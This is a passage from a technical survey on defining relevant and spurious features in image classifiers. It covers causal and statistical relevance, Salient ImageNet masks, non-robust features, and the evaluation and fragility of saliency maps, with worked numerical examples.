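The hospital token is a harder case, because it can predict the label for new patients too. Suppose half the X-rays in a set come from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 2% do. Only hospital A puts a metal token in the corner of the image. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. For a patient with a shadow, the chance of pneumonia is 60% if we don't know the hospital, 77% if the image has the token and 14% if it doesn't. The token changes the probability even when we already know whether there is a shadow, so it is strongly relevant.

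If both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 16%, the chance would be 60% with or without the token, and the token would be irrelevant. Whether a feature is statistically relevant thus depends on how the data was assembled. Choosing a mask on this basis would require the probabilities from the setting where the classifier will be used, and the training data may not show them.

### Relevance as a causal connection

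Under a causal definition, a feature is irrelevant if changing it while keeping everything else the same would not change the true label. Moving the token from one X-ray to another does not change whether either patient has pneumonia, so the token is irrelevant by this definition, regardless of the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this idea into a requirement on the classifier. They start from a variable $Z$ that an analyst thinks should not influence the prediction. $X(z)$ is the input that would have arisen if $Z$ had been $z$, with all else unchanged. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

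$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all values } z, z'$$

Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a product review, for example, should not affect a prediction of how helpful readers will find the review.

This can describe irrelevant features that a mask misses. If $Z$ is the hospital, then $X(z')$ is the X-ray that the same patient would have had at the other hospital, with a different machine, a different token and perhaps a different posture. That fits the pneumonia study, where the hospital could be identified from most regions of the image. But nobody has the second X-ray, whereas an experimenter can easily edit a token out of an image file.

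Applying a causal definition requires knowing how the labels came about. If the input determines the label, as when a person names the animal in a photograph, one can ask whether editing a feature would change the label. In other tasks the label comes first, as when a disease produces a shadow on an X-ray. Editing out the shadow doesn't change whether the patient has the disease, so by the same test the whole image would be irrelevant. It makes more sense there to ask which parts of the image would look different if the patient did not have the disease.

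Confounding or selection can make a feature predict the label even when neither causes the other. In confounding, a common cause affects both. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes and also receive more "helpful" votes, so cheerfulness predicts votes. In selection, the feature and the label both affect which examples enter the data. If a film needs 100 reviews to be included, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, genre will predict the score.

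Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if, given $Z$, the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect contains all the information the input adds about the label. The invented X-ray data fit this description, because the shadow is the only evidence besides the hospital. But Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether using an association is wrong for a given purpose. A doctor at hospital B would be right to treat a shadow as weaker evidence than a doctor at hospital A would. If the classifier is used only at these two hospitals and their rates stay the same, using the token makes it more accurate. The objection to using the token is that the rates may change or the classifier may be moved to a third hospital.

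Nobody can check counterfactual invariance from ordinary data, because each patient has only one of the two X-rays. Veitch and colleagues derive weaker conditions that can be tested on such data, and the right one depends on the causal structure. When the label affects the input, as in the X-ray case, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. A classifier that reports pneumonia whenever there is a shadow passes, since it flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy at both hospitals. When the input affects the label and the association with $Z$ comes from confounding alone, the output must be independent of $Z$ over all examples. The shadow classifier fails that condition, because it flags 31% of patients at hospital A and 11% at hospital B. Somebody who assumed the wrong structure would therefore reject a classifier that ignores the hospital.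 Passing the right condition does not prove invariance, because the condition concerns averages over groups and not individual images.

### Relevance as part of the object

For photographs, researchers usually ask people which features are relevant. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core for a category if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the category "band aid".

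The wording of the question affects the answers. In their first trials, Singla and Feizi told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the label. The workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. This is the problem of duplicated evidence again. The limbs are not needed because the head and fur are enough for the label, but by the same reasoning, the head would be spurious if the limbs and fur remained. Asking whether the feature is part of the object avoids the problem, since the answer for the limbs does not depend on what else is visible.

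Singla and Feizi's formal version uses the same condition as Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, that spurious features add nothing once the core features are known. They acknowledge that it is incomplete, and the X-ray example shows one way it can fail. If the shadow is the core feature, the token still changes the chance of pneumonia from 14% to 77%, so the token does not count as spurious. The formal version matches the informal one only when the rest of the image adds no information about the label beyond what the core features provide.

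| Definition | What one has to know | Two identical copies | Exclusive-or | Hospital token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How often features and labels occur together where the model will be used | Both weakly relevant | Both strongly relevant | Strongly relevant if the hospitals' rates differ |
| Causal | How the image and the label came about | May be relevant in one copy only | Both relevant if the flips determine the label | Irrelevant |
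| Part of the object | What the label means and what the feature shows | Both relevant if both show parts of the object | Depends on what they show | Irrelevant |

The causal entry for identical copies assumes that the label depends on one copy and that the other repeats it, so changing only the second would not change the label. If the two copies always agree in the data, we cannot tell from the data which one the label depends on.

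Whether a feature is part of the object depends on the category. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) note in *Spuriosity Rankings* that water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". They also found that one network's flower detector was core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) reports a feature, probably mountains, that is core for three categories, including "volcano", and spurious for three others, including "ski". A photograph's mask therefore depends on its label, so people can make masks for labelled training and test images, but not for a new image until they know what it shows.

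A spurious feature in this sense can still be useful evidence. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match, where the flame can be so bright that the matchstick is unrecognisable. The flame is not part of the matchstick, but without it a classifier may have little evidence that the image shows one.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

People can only vote on features they can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard image datasets also contain patterns that predict the label well but are invisible to people. They treat a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and take the label $y$ to be $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

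$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if some of the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

A feature can be both invisible and reliable. Suppose the label shifts each of 1,000 pixels by 0.01, up or down in a fixed pattern, and each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One pixel predicts the label correctly about 54% of the time. Averaging all 1,000, with signs matched to the pattern, reduces the noise to about 0.003, and the average predicts the label correctly more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.02 against the pattern changes the average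 from $+0.01$ to $-0.01$, which makes the prediction almost always wrong.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose a target category at random, for example "cat".
2. Find a small perturbation that makes a standard network answer "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
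4. Train a new network on such images only, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new network reached 63.3%, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a version of ImageNet with fewer categories, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. Because a little visible information about the new label can leak into the altered images, Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which they chose the same wrong label for every image of a category. The visible content of these images points to the wrong answer on the test, yet the networks still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. Since the perturbations helped the new networks classify unaltered photographs, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in those photographs.

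These features are relevant by the statistical definition, but people would call them irrelevant, or at least would not list them as parts of a dog. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the preference for visible features comes from people, and that nothing in ordinary training favours a tail over any other pattern that predicts as well. If people want a model to use only features they recognise, they have to build that preference into the training.

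Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that such features are useful in any deeper sense. They made one training set containing only the features of an adversarially trained network and another containing only those of a standard network. They trained new networks on each set, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images.

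With ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the ratio was 0.880 for robust features and 0.645 for non-robust ones. With contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, the ratios were 0.775 and 0.074. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that the supposedly robust training set gave only limited robustness under AutoAttack, so the two kinds of feature were less cleanly separated than they had seemed.

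The experiment shows that non-robust features are much harder to learn without labels. The 0.645 for ordinary training suggests that these features still predict the label. A method that trains without labels is unlikely to pick up a faint pattern, however closely the pattern follows the label. Whether a feature must work for every training method to count as "real" depends on how we define the word.

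Also, not every successful attack reveals a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular network rather than a predictive pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. The attack in the two-digit test seems to produce them, since a randomly drawn digit cannot help predict the label.

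The disagreement matters more for medical images, because a pattern no doctor can see might still be a sign of disease. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images did clearly better than chance on all five. Their accuracy, averaged over the categories, was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

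They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On unaltered tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the test images had blur, noise, changed contrast or similar faults, the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. The adversarially trained network did better under such faults on every image set except the pneumonia images. Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are worth keeping if accuracy on images like the training data is the only aim, but worth avoiding if image quality may vary or doctors need to understand the decision.

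These results show that the patterns are predictive and fragile, but not where they come from. A fine texture produced by diseased tissue and a trace left by a particular scanner could both predict the label in images from the same source. Blur would destroy both, but only the texture is causally relevant. Images from other hospitals would help tell them apart, and Mouton and colleagues list independently collected data as future work.

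A mask cannot separate the invisible pattern from the visible object, because both occupy the same pixels. The limit $\epsilon$ on changes to relevant pixels has more effect on which of them the classifier can use. If a classifier must withstand changes of 0.02 inside the object, it cannot rely on the 1,000-pixel pattern in the calculation above, even if that pattern is a true sign of disease. Requiring robustness in relevant features therefore favours the features that people can see.

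### How Salient ImageNet turned votes into masks

ImageNet has 1,000 categories with about 1,300 training images each, far too many for people to mark every feature by hand. Singla and Feizi reduced the work by asking about a network's internal features instead of individual images:

1. **Take a robust network.** They used a ResNet-50, a common design, that had gone through adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. Its last layer before the scores produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and each number is one internal feature. Earlier work had found that such features in robust networks often correspond to things people can name.
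2. **Pick five features per category.** For all training images that the network assigns to a category, they averaged each feature's value and multiplied it by the feature's weight in that category's score. They kept the five largest products. With 232 categories, this gave 1,160 pairs of a category and a feature.
3. **Make each feature visible.** For each pair they chose the five images with the highest values of the feature. They produced a heatmap showing where in each image the feature responded, and a copy of the image altered to strengthen it. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy made clear that the feature responded to the wires.
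4. **Ask people.** Five online workers looked at each pair, alongside the category's name, definition and three example images. They said whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose the main object the feature counted as core, and if most chose either of the other answers it counted as spurious.
5. **Extend the answer to more images.** For each pair, they took the 65 images of the category with the highest values of the feature and used the heatmaps as masks.

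The workers judged 1,000 pairs to be core and 160 to be spurious. They found at least one spurious feature in 93 of the 232 categories, and all five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The dataset has 52,521 images. Its soft masks take values between 0 and 1, with high values marking relevant features in core masks and irrelevant features in spurious masks.

Step 5 assumes that a feature responds to the same thing in all 65 images. Singla and Feizi tested this for the 160 spurious features by showing workers the five images with the highest values and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the features (95%), most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. Singla and colleagues later extended the votes to all 1,000 categories, which gave 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. They also ran a larger check on up to 260 images per pair. The core features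 passed 96.48% of the time and the spurious ones 86.83%, so the masks of irrelevant regions are less reliable than the masks of relevant ones.

The final judgement rests on the workers' idea of what belongs to an object, and most of them had only five pictures and a heatmap to judge from. Their written reasons mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times but the strengthened versions, which were meant to help with ambiguous heatmaps, only 29 times, so they probably made little use of them. A vote of three to two counts the same as a unanimous one. The workers did not test whether a feature predicts the label or whether changing it would change the label.

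Workers vote on which features are relevant, but they see only features that the network uses. Adversarial training discourages the network from using invisible patterns, so workers are unlikely to be asked about these. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, which suggests that looking beyond the first five would find more. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may miss properties without a location, such as a person's gender. The masks may not cover a whole feature, and many pixels lie in neither a core nor a spurious mask. Treating everything outside the core masks as irrelevant therefore includes regions that nobody judged.

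Wang and colleagues made the method easier to apply to other datasets by keeping the robust ImageNet network and retraining only its last layer for the new task. On a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, this approach revealed features that responded to faces instead of hair. They suggest that software could also replace the human voters, but they prefer to let people decide which cues a model should ignore.

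### Masks from segmentation models

A segmentation model can outline the object without crowd workers or an adversarially trained network. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used GroundedSAM, which finds and outlines whatever a text prompt names. They prompted it with the name of each photograph's category and treated everything outside the outline as background.

They compared the outlines with existing human-annotated masks for 12,419 ImageNet photographs in 919 categories. The average intersection over union (the area that two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers) was 0.93. For two masks of equal size, the program misses just under 4% of the object and wrongly includes an equal area elsewhere. This is close agreement for most purposes, though a few outlines could still be badly wrong.

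The agreement is about where the object is, not which pixels are relevant to the answer. Agarwal and colleagues included the words "foreground objects" in their prompt along with the category name, so that the outline would include distracting objects such as a bucket in front of an animal. They wanted to separate errors caused by the background from errors caused by anything in the foreground. If the same outline were used as a relevance mask, it would mark the bucket as relevant.

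Even a perfect outline of the named object can leave out relevant features or include irrelevant ones. In the matchstick photograph, it leaves out the flame, which may be the best evidence available. In the portraits labelled by hair colour, an outline of the person includes the face, which is irrelevant to the label. Prompting for "hair" would give a better mask there, but someone must first decide that only the hair matters. A poor decision affects any training that uses the masks, however precisely the program draws them.

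## Using saliency maps to find what the model relies on

A mask based on the task marks the pixels that should matter. To find which pixels a trained network relies on, practitioners usually start with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Making the map requires only the network and an image, with no annotators, so saliency maps are an appealing source of masks too.

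### How the main maps work

Each map explains one score $S(x)$, usually the score of the category that the network chose. The simplest is the input gradient:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

It has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. This describes only very small changes, and it can miss a feature that the output depends on. Take two features between 0 and 1 and the score

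$$S(a,b)=\min(2a,\,1)+0.3b.$$

The first term grows with $a$ until $a$ reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the feature is saturated above 0.5. At $a=0.8$ and $b=0.5$, the score is 1.15 and the gradient is $(0,\,0.3)$. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the score by 1.00 and setting $b$ to 0 lowers it by only 0.15, even though the gradient suggests that only $b$ matters.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual image:

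$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,dt.$$

In the example, $a$ goes from 0 to 0.8 along the path. Its gradient is 2 for the first 62.5% of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.25, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.00. The result for $b$ is 0.15. The two results add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. However, the results depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets 0, even if the network depends on its being black.

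Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid instead of single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0:

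$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{CAM}}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big).$$

Stretching the result to the size of the image produces a smooth patch that shows roughly where the evidence lies but cannot outline anything small.

Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls, so it needs no gradients. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced a version that learns which parts of an image affect the score most when altered. Occluding each feature in the example by setting it to 0 gives the same values as integrated gradients, 1.00 and 0.15.

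Occlusion fails when features duplicate the same evidence. If the score is $\min(a+b,\,1)$ and both features are 1, covering either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns 0 to both. The gradient is also 0 for both, while integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each. A low value on a saliency map therefore does not establish that the network ignores a pixel. Establishing that requires proving that some other set of pixels is sufficient for the answer.

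### Why a map cannot supply the relevance mask

A relevance mask taken from a network's own saliency map protects whatever that network uses, as with the hospital token. This is circular, because the features the network already uses determine which features it is supposed to use.

Suppose that most of the horse photographs in a training set carry a photographer's watermark. Let $h$ and $w$ measure how clearly the horse and the watermark are visible, each from 0 to 1. A network trained on this set computes the score $0.5h+2w-1$ and predicts "horse" when the score is positive. The gradient of the score is 0.5 with respect to $h$ and 2 with respect to $w$. A mask that keeps only the feature with the larger gradient therefore marks the watermark as relevant and the horse as irrelevant.

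A combined robustness test with this mask allows a change of 0.1 in the relevant feature and any change in the irrelevant one. The watermark network passes, because its score is still 0.8 when the horse vanishes and the watermark fades to 0.9. A sound classifier with the score $2h-1$ fails, because its score falls to $-1$. With a mask drawn from the task, the watermark network fails with a score of $-0.55$, and the sound classifier passes with 0.8. Training with the circular mask would be worse than testing with it, since it would teach a network to ignore horses.

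The map in this example is perfectly accurate, so better maps would not help. The judgement of relevance has to come from outside the network, as when Singla and Feizi ask people about each highlighted feature. Researchers can still test whether a map correctly identifies the features the network uses.

### Randomising the network

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3 and smaller networks for digits and clothing. They replaced the learned weights with random ones in steps, from the output down to the input (17 steps for Inception v3), and compared the new map with the original after each step. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the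 orders are unrelated.

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. When every weight was random, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, so it cannot describe anything the network has learned. It looks convincing because it traces the outlines in the image. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, which involves no trained network.

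With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when plus and minus signs were ignored. With the signs included, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same fall after randomising only the last layer. The bird stays visible because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel values, so the image shows through even if the gradient is pure noise.

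In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but classified new ones no better than chance. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, but their integrated-gradients maps still showed the digit so clearly that an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations.

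These tests can rule a method out, but passing them is only weak evidence that the method works, because a map can change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Removing the top-scored pixels

A more direct check is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall simply because images with deleted pixels look unlike anything the network has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

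The benchmark therefore retrains the model after removing pixels. It computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. It then trains five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and averages their accuracy on the altered test images. Removing the pixels that a good map scores highest should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels.

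| Method used to choose the 90% of pixels removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Input gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% |

All three basic methods did worse than random choice, partly because the ranking put pixels with strongly negative scores last. Squaring the scores before ranking, so that only their size counted, made all three slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than any of them.

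The table's results come from retrained networks, but the maps explain the original one, so the table doesn't rank the methods by how well they describe that network. Suppose that two features carry the same evidence and the original network uses only one of them. A correct map ranks that feature first, but after its removal a new network learns from the other feature and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and remove pixels in several stages, so that a sharp drop in accuracy can show where the last copy of the evidence disappears. Even so, retraining measures how much information the deleted pixels add to the remaining ones, which is closer to the pixels' statistical relevance than to the original network's use of them.

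The benchmark also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs without using a network to choose them. With half the pixels deleted, retrained networks scored 71% if the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered pixels have neighbours with similar values, whereas a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head. Song and colleagues then blurred a range of saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the benchmark score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

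This casts doubt on the best result in the table, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tends to remove whole objects. It also affects Grad-CAM, which they did not test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the benchmark on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing the maps from the paper's method eliminated most of the difference. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

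### Changing the map but not the answer

An attacker can also change a map while the network's answer stays the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes perturbations, invisible to people, that keep the predicted label but move the highlighted area to parts of the image a person would not consider important. Its examples, reproduced in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), include gradient and integrated-gradients maps and limit the perturbations to 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can even choose the new map. One barely altered photograph produced a map containing the words "this explanation was manipulated", although the network's output was almost the same.

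This can happen, for example, when the score is the larger of two features, $\max(a,b)$. At $(0.51,\,0.50)$ the gradient is $(1,\,0)$, and at $(0.50,\,0.51)$ it is $(0,\,1)$. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the saliency from one to the other, while the score stays at 0.51. Each gradient is correct for its own input, so Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than to a fault in the map methods. Dombrowski and colleagues trace it to the network's geometry and derive an upper limit on how far an attacker can shift a map.

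Someone auditing a network can't assume that a saliency map for one image holds for a nearly identical one. The map is also poor evidence if the person who supplied the image had a reason to hide something.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

People who use saliency maps in practice mainly hope they will expose shortcuts such as the watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks whose shortcuts they had planted. In one task, networks sorted X-rays of hands by bone age, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag on the training images of the pre-puberty group. In other versions, they used stripes or a blurred background as the shortcut. The other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

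They confirmed each shortcut by adding the signal to images that the network had placed in another category and counting how often its answer switched to the category that went with the signal. A network counted as a shortcut network if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and category.

They then compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ideal map for a shortcut network given a tagged image highlights only the tag. On the bone-age task, the shortcut network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to this ideal, so a user who looks for the tag will usually see it highlighted. But the maps of the normal network, which doesn't use the tag, scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the shortcut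 network's (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on it. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background.

A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the gradient maps of the shortcut and normal networks had a similarity of 0.37, and the guided backpropagation maps had a similarity of 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The 0.37 does not strongly support this, because by their own rule of thumb the two sets of maps look fairly different. However, a real user has no normal network to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

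They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned some participants that the classifier might have a shortcut. For the shortcut network, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw saliency maps, whether or not they had the warning. For the normal network, the median with saliency maps was 4. So the maps made people somewhat more doubtful of the shortcut network, but not enough to reject it. The median fell below 3 only among people who had the warning and used a different kind of explanation, which tests whether the output depends on a concept the user names in advance.

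### Why adversarial training gives sparser maps

Gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to look like noise. As networks become more robust, their maps start to show the shapes in the image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is a general property of robust networks and not just a side effect of adversarial training. The maps also become sparser, with most of the total score on fewer pixels.

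Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes a network's output $f$ by about $\sum_i\delta_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which changes the output by about

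$$\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

This is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient map's absolute values. Training against the attack therefore penalises that sum, and penalties on a sum of absolute values tend to push many of the values to zero.

The linear model of Moayeri and colleagues is a simple example. When the background feature varies three times as widely as the object feature, the per-pixel penalty is lowest with all the weight on the background, so the saliency map is sparse. For the same prediction, the $\ell_2$ penalty is lowest with weights of 0.1 on the object and 0.3 on the background, so the model uses both features.

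Lunk and colleagues prove their result for networks with one hidden layer and a variant of adversarial training that also penalises large weights. The result holds in the limit where the number of images and neurons grows while $\epsilon$ and the weight penalty shrink at suitable rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest expected loss, training then selects one that minimises a combination of the average gradient sum and a measure of the network's complexity. The proof does not cover deep networks or standard adversarial training, but experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit the explanation. Networks trained with larger $\epsilon$ had smaller gradient sums and sparser maps, and in another comparison $\ell_2$ training did not increase sparsity. The network used to build Salient ImageNet was trained with the $\ell_2$ version, so this explanation does not account for its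 recognisable features.

The linear model's sparse solution ignores the object, so a sparse map also doesn't prove that a network uses the right features. The penalty favours whichever feature gives the prediction with the smallest weights, whether or not that feature is relevant to the task. A network that uses only a watermark would have a very sparse map. Some training methods take relevance into account by penalising gradients in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant.

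Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how adversarial training changes saliency maps, using the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if one pixel has the entire score. Adversarial training raised the index for gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74 on small images of clothing and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-category selection from ImageNet. The maps did not become correspondingly more accurate. On a pixel-removal test where higher is better, the score fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing, rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette.

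Adversarial training also improved one kind of stability in the saliency maps while worsening another. Random noise in the image disturbed the maps less, but relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output scores, got worse on all three datasets. It rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on clothing (lower is better), from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Both results are possible because adversarial training makes the output scores move less, so the map can change more relative to the output even if it changes less overall. In practice, two images that get almost the same scores can still have noticeably different maps. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reversed part of the increase, lowering the clothing figure to 11.77 with almost the same sparsity.

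People preferred the sparser maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each map led them to trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 after adversarial training combined with smoothing. The students saw only the images and maps and could not check which pixels the networks used, so their ratings measure how convincing the maps look.

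### From a suspicion to a test

Saliency maps are still an easy way to find features worth testing. If the maps of many horse photographs highlight the same corner, someone can look there, notice the watermark and suspect a shortcut. They can then remove the watermark from horse photographs, add it to others, and check whether the classifier's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used this method to establish which of their own networks had shortcuts before they computed any maps.

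A saliency map can help follow up a suspicion only if the images contain the suspected feature and the map explains the score of the category that the feature goes with. For the watermark, that means using watermarked photographs and the score for "horse". The editing test is still necessary because, as the dog photographs show, a map can highlight a feature that the network doesn't use. The test is also worth running when the map highlights nothing suspicious, because saturated features, duplicated evidence and a blurred background can all go unnoticed.

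## Proving that pixels are irrelevant to one decision

A verifier can prove that pixels are irrelevant to a single decision, which a saliency map cannot do. It tries to prove that a chosen set of pixels can vary within stated limits without changing the network's answer. If it succeeds, the remaining pixels form a sufficient pixel set, meaning that the answer stays the same if they keep their values and the other pixels stay within those limits.

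### What the guarantee covers

Divide the pixels of an image $x$ into a set $A$ that stays fixed and the rest, which are free to change. The set $A$ is sufficient with limit $\epsilon$ if

$$\hat{y}(x+\delta)=\hat{y}(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\delta_i=0\text{ for }i\in A\text{ and }|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\text{ for }i\notin A,$$

where all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. This has the same form as invariance to irrelevant features, with a mask of 1 on the free pixels. But that mask came from the task, whereas here a program finds the free pixels by testing the network.

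The guarantee covers only one network, one image and one range of change, but within those limits it is more informative than a saliency score. For example, a network might output "yes" when the saturated score from the previous section, $\min(2a,1)+0.3b$, is at least 1. At $a=0.8$ and $b=0.5$, the first term is already 1, so $b$ can take any value without changing the output, while setting $a$ to 0 changes it to "no". The sufficient set is therefore $\{a\}$, even though the gradient with respect to $a$ is 0.

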